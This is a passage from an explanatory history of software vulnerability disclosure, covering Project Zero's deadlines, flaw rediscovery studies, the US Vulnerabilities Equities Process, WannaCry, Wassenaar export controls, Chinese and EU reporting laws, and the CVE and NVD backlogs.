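Willis described the 2021 rule as giving vendors more time, but it did so only for those that took longer than 60 days to patch. If a vendor patched on day 20, the details were published 40 days earlier than under the previous rule. Willis admitted that the rule was a slight step back for defenders who wanted the details quickly, and presented it as a starting point for shorter deadlines. He expected to reach 84 plus 28 days in 2022, but the rule was still 90 plus 30 in July 2025.

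Schoen (2022) published the fullest account of vendors' performance. Of 376 flaws reported between 2019 and 2021, vendors had fixed 351. Fixes took an average of 67 days for flaws reported in 2019, 54 for 2020 and 52 for 2021. Linux developers averaged 25 days, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Schoen blamed Microsoft's average partly on its monthly release schedule. He warned that the samples were small and that the team's choice of targets could affect the averages as much as the vendors' conduct.

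For open-source browsers, he could also separate the time taken to write a fix from the time taken to ship it. Chrome's developers took about 5 days to write a public fix and 25 more to ship it. For WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, writing the fix took about 12 days and shipping it took about 61 more. During those 61 days, anyone could read the corrected code and use it to find the flaw.

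**Notice within a week, July 2025.** A similar delay prompted the latest revision. Project Zero had been studying chips and the software that controls them. One company writes the fix for a flaw in these, and others must build it into phones. The companies that had to build it in could be slow to pick up a fix, or not know one was coming. From 29 July 2025, about a week after reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publish the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expired. Willis called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The 90 plus 30 day deadlines did not change.

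Project Zero updated its totals the same day. Since the grace period began in February 2015, it had set a 90-day deadline for 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 in the grace period, a success rate of 96.9 per cent. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch.

Subtracting these from the totals since 2014 leaves 204 earlier flaws, of which Project Zero published 35 unpatched. The failure rate therefore fell from about 17 per cent to 3 per cent. But the share fixed within the original 90 days rose only from roughly 83 per cent to 85, so most of the improvement after 2015 came from the extra fortnight. The deadline probably had its main effect earlier, when it ended half-year waits for fixes.

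### How often two people find the same flaw

A long window is safe only if rediscovery is rare, because otherwise each extra day leaves people open to an unknown attack. Google argued in 2015 that attackers spent far more than defenders on looking for flaws, so advanced attackers often knew of a flaw in an important product before Google's own team did. Willis wrote in 2020 that the team regularly found flaws that attackers had already used, but neither source gave a rate of rediscovery.

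In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla tried to infer how often two people find the same flaw. He used the publication dates of flaws in several operating systems to check whether discoveries became rarer as a product aged, as they should if finders were using up a limited supply. He saw no clear sign of that. If the supply was large, two people would seldom find the same flaw, and looking for flaws in order to publish them might do more harm than good. The argument is indirect, because discoveries also depend on how many people are looking and how hard.

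In 2017 two groups tried to measure rediscovery directly. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation obtained records of 207 secret exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016, and checked how many of the flaws had since become public. They estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that outsiders found 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. According to CyberScoop, the figure was 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over all 14 years, and an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

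The journalist Hanno Böck objected that nobody could calculate a rate of rediscovery from one group's collection without knowing what everyone else held. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that the study counted flaws that became public, whereas critics of secrecy worry about an enemy who finds one and keeps quiet. For both reasons, the RAND figures are better read as a minimum. The group may also have kept the flaws it thought others were least likely to find.

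The other team counted flaws that more than one party had reported. The first version of their paper, in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent were rediscovered within a year. Within days Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. The October revision, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), used about 2,600 flaws and lowered the overall rate to 12.7 per cent. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android, still above the 1 to 9 per cent found in earlier studies. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the repeat discoveries came in the month after the first.

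If finders report 1,000 flaws, the RAND figure implies that others would learn of about 9 during a 90-day window. The revised figure implies that 127 would have a second finder, and if Chrome and Android were typical, more than 76 of those would be found again in the first month.

The studies can both be roughly right, because they looked at different flaws. Duplicate discoveries are more common in popular products with many paid hunters than in a private stockpile of difficult exploits. Neither study shows how many of the second finders were criminals or spies. For setting a deadline, the timing of rediscovery in the second study matters more than the overall rate. If most rediscovery happens within a month, cutting a window from 120 days to 90, or from 90 to 84, removes little of the risk. But some of the early clustering may occur because people stop reporting a flaw once the vendor has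 patched it, and Chrome patches quickly.

### Objections to a rule made by Google

Schneier, who co-wrote the rediscovery study, liked the extra pressure that the 2025 change put on vendors. But in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), he objected that Google was "not a neutral vulnerability hunting party", since it gained whenever customers lost confidence in a competitor. Between 2019 and 2021 Project Zero sent 96 reports to Microsoft, 85 to Apple and 60 to Google.

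Google says it holds its own products to the same deadline and gives its other teams no advance warning of flaws in software they depend on. It finished 55 of its 56 fixes in time, which supports the first claim. But equal deadlines do not make the arrangement neutral. Google's researchers choose which products to examine, and a 90-day limit is easier to meet for a company that can update its browser every few weeks than for one whose fixes have to pass through phone makers.

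Microsoft's older objection was that publishing an unpatched flaw puts users in danger. Project Zero replies that its reports usually describe one part of an attack that needs several, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could manage without the report. It adds that the patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. This is plausible for a modern browser or phone, but the team gives no count of attacks, and it concedes that attackers wait for published flaws that need little further work. The Windows flaw that Ormandy published in 2010 seems to have been one of those, although he gave five days' notice, far less than Project Zero's 90.

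Project Zero also admits that some vendors deal with its reports before those without a deadline. It recommends that more researchers set deadlines. That would remove the favouritism, but a vendor that hired no more engineers would then have to miss some of the dates.

Schneier also worried that announcing a flaw without indicating its severity could cause needless panic. Willis thought that by 2025 people knew all complex software had flaws and would not be surprised by news of one more. Project Zero has extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors that no single vendor could repair.

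### From one team's policy to common practice

Project Zero's rule applied from its first reports in 2014, and no other organisation had to approve it. Its effect on other researchers took longer. In February 2015, when Yahoo already had a 90-day policy, the team invited other researchers to copy its text verbatim. In January 2020, Tom's Hardware's *Google Project Zero Tests New Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reported that most researchers either coordinated publication with the vendor or allowed it at least 90 days. Facebook's researchers adopted a similar policy that September, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. In April 2021, Stahie's *Google's Project Zero Changes the 90-Day Disclosure Policy* called the 90-day wait widely adopted and credited Google's example.

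| Starting point | To January 2020 | To April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Google proposes 60 days, 20 July 2010 | 9 years 6 months | 10 years 9 months |
| Google announces Project Zero, 15 July 2014 | 5 years 6 months | 6 years 9 months |

These end dates are based on journalists' impressions, since nobody seems to have surveyed the people who find flaws. About six years is a fair estimate for general adoption if that means most researchers regarded 90 days as the normal wait, but it overstates adoption if that means most flaws came under a 90-day deadline. ZDI, which still allows 120 days, published 1,450 advisories in 2018 alone, while Project Zero set 2,131 deadlines in eleven years. ZDI says the research firm Omdia attributed to it more than half of all the disclosures Omdia measured in 2019.

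The number of days therefore never became uniform. The practice of announcing a publication date in advance, and keeping to it even if the vendor was not ready, spread further. CERT/CC had done this since 2000, but Google's researchers were only beginning to in 2010. ISO/IEC 29147, published five months before Project Zero opened, contained no deadline, and no law required finders to set one. A vendor that disliked Google's date could ask for 14 more days or negotiate, but it had no committee to appeal to.

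## Governments and the flaws they keep or regulate, 2010 to 2026

Researchers' disclosure deadlines don't apply to intelligence agencies. Agencies also look for flaws or buy them, and they may prefer not to tell the vendor, because a patch would close their way into a foreign target's computers. Governments have therefore had to decide which flaws to disclose, and more recently some have ordered companies to report flaws in their products.

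### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

In the United States, several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide together whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the vendor. "Equities" are the interests each agency has in a flaw. The National Security Agency (NSA) may want to use it for spying, for example, while the Department of Homeland Security wants the vendor to fix it. Under the written policy, dated 16 February 2010, an agency that learned of a flaw unknown to the vendor and the public had to notify a secretariat at the NSA, which told the other agencies. A review board settled disagreements. The policy was secret until 2015, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained a censored copy through a lawsuit.

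In December 2013, a panel President Obama appointed after Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA recommended a stricter policy. It said the government should generally have flaws patched quickly and keep one only rarely and briefly, after senior officials from all the agencies concerned had reviewed it.

The public argument began with Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic for much of the web. An OpenSSL feature let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years when a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon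 found it independently, within days of each other. It became public on 7 April 2014.

On 11 April 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years. The agency denied it the same day. On 12 April the National Security Council said the government should disclose flaws in commercial and open-source software unless there was a clear national security or law enforcement need to withhold them, according to *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014). Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, gave a fuller statement on 28 April in *Heartbleed* (Daniel, 2014). He repeated that the government had not known of the flaw. He wrote that "building up a huge stockpile" of flaws would not serve national security, but that keeping none would cost the country intelligence.

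Daniel listed nine things he wanted to know when an agency proposed to keep a flaw. Several concerned the danger, such as how widely people used the vulnerable system, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, and whether a patch was possible. Others concerned the intelligence, including how badly the government needed it and whether there was another way to get it. He also asked how likely someone else was to find the flaw. Teams from the RAND Corporation and Harvard tried to measure this rediscovery rate three years later. There were no "hard and fast rules" for weighing the answers.

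Reactions were divided. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who had served in the Bush administration, admired the statement for explaining what was at stake, but he also took it to imply that the policy itself fell short (Goldsmith 2014, *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities*). Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that after the revelations about NSA hacking, some sceptics did not believe the denial about Heartbleed.

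Daniel's post, published 21 days after Heartbleed, mostly made public a policy that already existed, so it should not be counted among the quickest responses in the history of disclosure rules. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heartbleed* reported officials as saying that the administration would soon begin a new evaluation process, but Daniel wrote that "this spring, we re-invigorated our efforts to implement existing policy". The 2010 document supports his account. US intelligence officials had also said on 11 April that the revival followed the panel's advice, so it was under way before Heartbleed became public. The government had had the procedure for about four years but seems to have used it little.

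### Stolen exploits

None of Daniel's nine questions asked how likely it was that somebody would steal the exploit from the government.

On 13 August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. The first files were about three years old, and one exploited a flaw in Cisco's firewalls that Cisco had not known about. On 14 April 2017 the group released a set of Windows exploits. The most powerful, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in the service that Windows computers use to share files. Microsoft had patched the flaw on 14 March, after skipping its regular monthly release for the first time in February. Most observers concluded that the NSA had warned Microsoft once it knew about the theft.

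WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017. It combined EternalBlue with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It spread as a worm, like Slammer and Blaster, reaching more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupting at least 81 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England. Computer owners had had 59 days to install the patch, longer than before Blaster, but those still running Windows XP had no free patch until Microsoft made one in response to the attack.

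Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, blamed the stockpiling of flaws and compared the theft to the loss of Tomahawk missiles. His comparison leaves out the patch, which would have protected most of the victims. But the NSA's secrecy did matter, because the patch would have had years to spread if the agency had told Microsoft when it first found the flaw. The theft also gave WannaCry's authors a reliable exploit that they might not have been able to write themselves.

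The White House published a charter for the process on 15 November 2017. Henderson (2017), in *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure*, reported that Rob Joyce, Daniel's successor, had spent the previous few months reviewing the process. Dark Reading (2017) described the charter as a response to demands for openness that had grown since the Shadow Brokers leaks. The Washington Times (2017) called it the first public explanation of how the government decides whether to disclose flaws, but Daniel's post had explained this earlier, though in far less detail.

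| Starting point | Date | Time to the published charter |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies adopt the secret policy | 16 February 2010 | 7 years 9 months |
| Heartbleed becomes public | 7 April 2014 | 3 years 7 months |
| The Shadow Brokers begin publishing | 13 August 2016 | 15 months |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 187 days |

The 14-page charter named ten departments and agencies with seats on the review board, from the CIA to the Treasury and the Department of Commerce, and kept the NSA as secretariat. The secretariat had one business day to circulate a new flaw to the other agencies, which then had five business days to say whether they had an interest in it and whether they agreed with the proposal to disclose or keep it. If they disagreed, specialists had seven more business days to reach agreement before the matter went to the board. After a decision to disclose, the government aimed to tell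 the vendor within seven business days. Each year, the board would review the flaws it had kept. The listed considerations now included how likely attackers were to discover "or acquire knowledge of" the flaw, which could include theft.

Officials said the process usually favoured defence. One quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws. Outsiders could not check the officials' claim because the government published no totals, although critics had argued in 2016 that it could report how many flaws agencies found, disclosed and kept without revealing how they found them. The charter also exempted flaws covered by agreements with partners or by sensitive operations, so an agency that bought a flaw under a confidentiality agreement might never have to submit it.

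On 17 May 2017, five days after WannaCry, members of Congress from both parties introduced the PATCH Act, which would have written the review board into law. It never came to a vote. Congress did pass a defence bill, signed on 20 December 2019, that requires an annual report of the numbers to its intelligence committees, with part of the report unclassified. The first public figures covered 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which had already been through the process in earlier years. The government has not published the number it kept.

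### Export controls on intrusion software

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process was slow to become public, but it did little harm to the people who report flaws. Export controls harmed them more, because governments agreed on the wording before most researchers had heard of it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that keep common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. It is not a formal treaty. Members change the lists by consensus, usually at a meeting each December, and each applies the changes through its own export law. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists found evidence that European companies had offered spyware to authoritarian governments. The members added "intrusion software" to the lists in December 2013, less than three years after the uprisings began, which was quick for 41 governments acting by consensus.

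The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections that also either extracted or altered data, or changed a program's normal path so that it ran instructions supplied from outside. That describes spyware but also most serious exploits, so a finder who wrote forty lines of code to prove a flaw to a vendor would have written intrusion software. The drafters saw part of this problem and controlled only the tools for creating, operating or delivering such software, and the technology needed to develop it. But a finder who explains to a vendor how an exploit works may be handing over that technology.

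EU members began applying the controls at the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department published its draft on 20 May 2015 and allowed 60 days for comments. The draft would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and the department would normally have refused one for products that contained zero-day exploits.

Nearly 300 comments came in, most of them hostile. Researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign vendor. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export, so a security company with staff from ten countries might need licences for its own meetings. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. The delay worried people as much as the paperwork, since a licence could take weeks and Google's disclosure deadline for flaws already under attack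 was seven days. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard, which then owned the Zero Day Initiative, withdrew from a contest in Tokyo for hacking mobile phones because Japan had adopted the controls.

The Commerce Department said in July 2015 that it would rewrite the draft. By March 2016 the US government had concluded that the lists themselves were the problem and decided to renegotiate them. Katie Moussouris, who had explained Microsoft's switch to "coordinated" disclosure in 2010, joined the US delegation as a technical expert. In December 2016 the other members accepted little of what the delegation asked for, so the US had to wait another year. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and narrowed the controls on tools to those that command or deliver spyware.

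The United States published a new rule on 21 October 2021 that allowed most exports without a licence but kept restrictions for governments that Washington regards as a security concern. After one postponement, the rule took effect on 7 March 2022, eight years and three months after the original listing.

The Wassenaar members took four years to correct the wording, longer than they had needed to adopt it. Some of the damage came from the American draft, since EU members had been using the same definition for two years with no obvious collapse in reporting. Researchers exposed the mistake during a routine 60-day comment period. The Wassenaar members had held nothing comparable before they agreed on the text.

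### Compulsory reporting in China and the EU

China was the first large country to require vendors in general to report flaws. Neither the equities process nor the export controls obliged companies to do so. A first draft of China's regulation came out in June 2019. Three government bodies, led by the internet regulator, published the final version on 13 July 2021, and it took effect seven weeks later, on 1 September.

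In China, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not a patch exists or anyone has exploited the flaw. Under the same regulation, finders may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a patch unless they have consulted the vendor and reported to the authorities. They also may not publish exploits or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the vendor. Culp had asked for much of this in 2001.

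Critics objected that the government would know about thousands of unpatched flaws that its spies could use. Microsoft suggested in November 2022 that the regulation might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares its reports with bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service. This evidence is circumstantial, because neither account traced a particular attack to a particular report. The concern is still reasonable, since the regulation contains no published procedure like the American one for deciding what the state may do with a flaw.

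The ministry soon imposed a penalty that went further than the text of the regulation. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, to the Apache Software Foundation volunteers who maintain it, which was good practice by international standards. In December the ministry suspended its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Alibaba had not made the software, and the regulation only encouraged finders to report flaws to the ministry.

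The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act on 15 September 2022. It applies to almost all products sold in the EU that contain software. Its reporting duty covers only severe security incidents and those flaws for which there is reliable evidence of an attack.

| | China's regulation | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | June 2019 | 15 September 2022 |
| Reporting duty begins | 1 September 2021 | 11 September 2026 |
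| From proposal to duty | 2 years 2 months | 4 years |
| Flaws covered | Any in the company's products | Those that attackers are using |
| First report due | 2 days | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Industry ministry | National response team and ENISA |

ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the rest of the timetable. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of the company becoming aware of the attack. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available, while the final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. A company that never produces a remedy for a vulnerability therefore has no deadline for its final report. The Act's duty to fix flaws closes this gap, but it does not apply until 11 December 2027.

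The main criticism of the EU rule resembled the criticism of China. In October 2023 more than fifty security specialists warned EU legislators that dozens of agencies would soon hold a live list of unpatched flaws. They said thieves would want the list and governments might be tempted to use it, and asked that reports be due only after a remedy existed. Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but changed who receives the reports. The Commission had proposed sending them straight to ENISA. Under the final text they go at the same time to ENISA and to the response team of one member state, which passes them to other countries where the product is on sale. In exceptional cases that team can delay passing them on, and ENISA then gets only part of the report.

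### The first months of EU reporting

The EU had almost two years between the Cyber Resilience Act's entry into force in December 2024 and the first reports, but the practical arrangements were barely ready. The Commission published its guidance on 27 July 2026. Companies learned which national teams would receive their reports only on 4 September, a week before the duty began (cyberresilienceact.eu, *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States*, 2026). ENISA released the reporting platform's address and user manual on 10 September, as cyberresilienceact.eu noted the next day. That same week, the German industry association Bitkom found that three in ten companies were prepared (*Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

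The platform opened on time, on 11 September. The 15 October version of ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a fairly basic service. The platform is available only in English. Large companies cannot connect their own systems to it, so they have to enter each report by hand. It does not yet accept voluntary reports, and anyone other than the manufacturer who finds a flaw has to contact a national team directly.

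The platform also miscounted the 72-hour deadline, setting it at 48 hours after the company sent its first warning. If a manufacturer learned of an attack at nine on Monday morning and sent its warning at eleven, the law gave it until nine on Thursday to send the full notification, but the platform would mark it overdue from eleven on Wednesday. The sooner a company sent its warning, the sooner it would see the false alarm. ENISA planned to correct this, and upgraded the platform on 4 November, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page.

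Manufacturers found it harder to tell when the 24 hours began. A customer's complaint, a rumour and a confirmed break-in are different kinds of evidence, and *CRA-Meldepflicht* (2026), an article for German engineers, advised companies to decide internally when a tip becomes something they must report. The duty covers machines that customers bought years ago, which a manufacturer may no longer follow closely. But a company does not have to report an attack it knew about before 11 September.

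In its first assessment, on 1 December, the German government said reporting was working but there were problems with capacity and with the bodies that will test products, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Neither Germany nor ENISA had published the number of reports by then. ENISA's first report on trends is due within two years of when reporting began, so outsiders may not be able to judge until September 2028 whether the information leads to faster patches.

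### Orders, lists and laws

Responses to WannaCry allow a rough comparison of speeds, because the European Commission also cited the worm when it proposed the Cyber Resilience Act. The White House published its charter 187 days after the worm, Congress required annual figures after two years and seven months, and the EU's reporting duty began after nine years and four months.

The White House could move quickly because it controlled the agencies involved and already had a process in place. But a later president can rewrite such a policy or stop applying it, much as the 2010 version seems to have gone unused until 2014. Orders to agencies can also be far stricter than any law for companies. In May 2026 CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies three days to fix one flaw in Ivanti's device-management software (*Policy Pulse*, 2026, a weekly briefing from the group disclose.io),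 but private companies could ignore the deadline.

A list such as Wassenaar's changes once a year, at the annual meeting. Any one member can block a proposal, and one that fails in December must wait twelve months. If a proposal passes, members still have to change their national laws. Errors in the list are therefore unusually hard to correct.

Legislation took longest in the European Union, where Parliament and the member states both had to agree and companies then had 21 months to prepare for the first duty. China's ministries needed no such agreement and finished in about half the time. European legislators used some of the extra years to respond to the specialists' warning about unpatched flaws. Chinese authorities consulted the public on the 2019 draft, but the final rules still required companies to report every flaw to the state within two days.

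## Backlogs at CVE and the National Vulnerability Database, 1999 to 2026

Once a flaw is public, most organisations find out whether it affects them through two US government-funded lists, CVE and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). For years, reports grew faster than the lists' staff and funding, and no worm or theft forced either list to change its rules. The public noticed the problem only when processing stalled, at CVE in 2015 and at NVD in 2024.

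### How a flaw gets a number

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened the CVE list in September 1999 with 321 entries. Steve Christey, who later co-wrote the withdrawn IETF draft on disclosure, had been planning to buy a vulnerability scanner, a program that checks computers for known flaws. According to Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009), he realised he could not compare scanners fairly because the information came from several sources that did not match up. CVE solved this problem by giving each flaw a shared number.

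The invented flaw in the office file-exchange program would now get its number as follows.

1. The finder looks for the CVE Numbering Authority that covers the product. This is an organisation with the right to assign identifiers, usually for its own software. If no authority covers the product, she fills in a web form at MITRE, the authority of last resort.
2. The authority reserves an identifier made up of the year and a serial number. EternalBlue's flaw, for example, is CVE-2017-0144. The record stays empty for now, so the vendors can refer to the flaw during the embargo without revealing anything.
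3. When the embargo ends, the authority fills in the record with a description, the affected products and links to the vendor's advisory. Sometimes it is late, and people cite a number that leads to an empty page. The CVE Program calls these identifiers "reserved but public" and asks anyone who sees one to report it.
4. About an hour after publication, NVD copies the record automatically.
5. An NVD analyst enriches it.

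Enrichment has four parts. The analyst scores the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 under a standard called CVSS by answering eight questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the program over a network and whether the attack needs a password. A flaw scores 9.8 if anyone on the Internet can use it to take complete control without a password or the victim's help. The analyst also assigns a weakness type, such as failing to check the length of a file name, and labels the links. Finally, the analyst lists exactly which versions of which products have the flaw, in a fixed, machine-readable format.

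A scanner that uses NVD compares the list of products affected by a vulnerability with the software on each computer. If the list is missing, the scanner may report nothing, and an office with the vulnerable version will believe it is safe. Severity scores help administrators decide what to patch first. In the month before 7 April 2026, NIST, the government standards institute that runs NVD, counted about 300,000 visitors a day. Together they downloaded an average of 22 terabytes daily.

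Analysts spend about 80 per cent of their enrichment time scoring vulnerabilities and listing the affected products, according to *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department. Listing products takes longer than scoring, especially when NIST's dictionary of product names has no entry for the software.

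### Running out of digits

The original CVE format left four digits for the serial number, so MITRE could issue at most 9,999 identifiers a year. In January 2007, Christey warned the programme's board that the list might reach this limit within the year, as MITRE had assigned nearly 7,000 identifiers for 2006. His message, CVE Program's *The CVE-10K Problem* (2007), offered four solutions: using letters as well as digits, making the year random, adding 1,000 to the year once the numbers ran out, or adding a fifth digit. Each would cause problems. For example, Christey expected readers to mistake the year 3007 for a typing error and correct it, and some software would cut off a fifth digit.

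The board had time to decide because the number of records fell over the next few years. It voted in April 2013 on three options, and two tied. In May, 15 of 18 votes went to a serial number of any length, according to the CVE Program's *CVE ID Syntax Change (Archived)*. The new format took effect on 1 January 2014, but that September Christey (2014) warned in *CVE ID Syntax Change* that some people had still not heard about it. MITRE issued the first longer numbers on 13 January 2015. Two months later, the CVE Program (2015) knew of no significant errors, only minor annoyance over sorting.

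The vote came six years and four months after Christey's warning, but the delay did no harm because the new format was in force a year before anyone needed it. This is a rare case of a rule that changed before the shock arrived. It helped that the change required little of MITRE and that the makers of other tools had more than a year to prepare.

Christey's message contained a second warning that was harder to act on, because the board could add digits to CVE IDs but could not increase CVE's funding. Vulnerabilities were growing faster than that funding, which had been mostly flat, and he thought that handling more than about 20,000 a year would need a "paradigm shift" across the industry. Annual additions to the list passed 20,000 in 2021.

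### Requests without answers

In June 2015 a researcher using the name mancha wrote to an open-source security mailing list about requests he had sent to MITRE in mid-February, and asked for a firm timetable for clearing the backlog (mancha 2015, *MITRE delays persist*). Christey had already replied that some requests raised difficult questions about how to describe a flaw, and that MITRE did not set a timeline for all of them. mancha answered that his own requests were ordinary and did not deserve four months of discussion.

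Flaws without an identifier were hard for customers and scanners to track. Black Duck, a company that checks software for known flaws, summarised a press investigation which found that 130 flaws in industrial control systems and 51 in medical devices never received an identifier in 2015. MITRE disputed comparisons with other databases because they define a vulnerability differently. But Black Duck's *Closing the CVE gap* reported that board members agreed there was a gap, with some estimates of its size around 35 per cent.

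NVD's yearly totals show the effect of the delays.

| Year | Records published (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,200 |
| 2014 | 7,900 |
| 2015 | 6,500 |
| 2016 | 6,400 |
| 2017 | 14,700 |
| 2018 | 16,500 |
| 2020 | 18,300 |
| 2023 | 29,000 |
| 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | 48,200 |

The 2014 figure is unusually high. *Our New Year Vulnerability Trends Prediction* (jericho, 2015) traced about 1,380 of that year's records to a single researcher's project. Excluding those, CVE published about 6,500 records a year from 2014 to 2016 even though MITRE was reporting a surge in requests, which suggests that CVE was working at capacity.

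MITRE acknowledged the problem on 11 March 2016. Ten days later it blamed the growth in Internet-connected devices and admitted it had not expected so many requests, according to the CVE Program's *2016 News & Events (Archive)* (2016). By then it had proposed a solution to the board and withdrawn it after some members objected.

That March, a group of volunteers set up the Distributed Weakness Filing system to number flaws themselves, as Help Net Security's *Infosec pros point at problem with CVE system, offer alternative* describes. The system used the same format as CVE, and its founder wanted the people closest to each flaw to assign the number. MITRE made the group a numbering authority on 24 May, 74 days after admitting the delays. The volunteers used seven-digit numbers to keep theirs distinct.

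MITRE then made many more organisations numbering authorities. There were 23 in April 2016, most of them large software companies, and 47 by 23 December. On 18 November, 21 months after mancha's first unanswered requests, MITRE published written rules for them. By 2025 there were more than 450.

The number of records more than doubled in 2017. The numbering authorities probably account for much of that increase, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had funded CVE since 2003, had also raised the program's budget the year before. The number of flaws can hardly have doubled in a year, so most of the jump must have come from recording flaws that would previously have gone without a number. Comparisons with 2016 therefore exaggerate later growth. The inspector general expected more than 60,000 records in 2026 and called that a nearly tenfold rise in a decade, but it is only about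 four times the 2017 total.

A vendor that numbers its own flaws also has some control over what the public record contains, and it may prefer a short, vague entry. MITRE accepted that risk in exchange for speed. The change also moved the bottleneck to NVD, because hundreds of organisations could now create records but the same small team of analysts had to handle them all.

### The House committee's inquiry

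Press reports about the delays led the House Energy and Commerce Committee to write to MITRE and DHS on 31 March 2017. MITRE did not tell the CVE board about the letters. In the CVE Editorial Board's *On the topic of MITRE/Board transparency* (2017), one member asked in May why nobody had told the board. A DHS official said that the committee was only asking questions and had no oversight of his department. Another member replied that MITRE had only just published a dozen identifiers for OpenSSL flaws from September 2016, and that such delays were why Congress was asking.

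The committee reported on 27 August 2018, after 17 months. It found that DHS had awarded or modified the CVE contract 30 times in seven years, according to CyberScoop's *House panel rips CVE contracting and oversight policies*. Defense Daily reported that funding fell from $6.7 million in 2012 to $1.7 million in 2015, then rose to $4 million in 2016. The 2015 backlog came after funding had fallen by three quarters, so MITRE's explanation, the spread of connected devices, was at best partial.

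The House Energy and Commerce Committee gave MITRE some credit for its reforms but thought they dealt with symptoms. It saw short-term contracts and a lack of oversight as the underlying causes, and said "significant changes to the very foundation" of the programme were necessary (*Letters to DHS and MITRE Corporation Regarding CVE Program Recommendations*). It recommended that CVE have its own line in the DHS budget and a review every two years, though DHS could decline to adopt either.

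### One day's notice

On 15 April 2025 MITRE wrote to the CVE board that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. The letter quickly became public. If MITRE had stopped work, the numbering authorities could have kept using identifiers they had already reserved, but no one would have issued them new blocks or maintained the central list. On 16 April CISA, the part of DHS that now sponsors CVE, used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months.

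CISA later attributed the episode to contract administration and denied that it had run short of money. If so, the danger was the one the House committee had described six years and seven months earlier. A programme that depends on short contracts can come close to stopping even when everyone involved wants it to continue.

Within hours of the warning, a group of CVE board members announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation. They had been planning it for about a year, and argued that a list the whole world uses should not depend on a single government. In Luxembourg, the national response team announced a system in which several bodies could assign numbers without a central office. On 13 May ENISA opened a European vulnerability database. An EU directive of December 2022 had ordered ENISA to build it, so it was not a response to the scare.

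None of these projects replaced CVE. In September 2026 MITRE still operated the system and ran the programme's secretariat, and the programme's website still named CISA, which pays for the system, as sponsor. The board, whose members come from government, industry and research, advises on policy. According to *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), people from CISA, MITRE, GitHub and several security companies attended the board's August meeting. The numbering authorities write most of the records.

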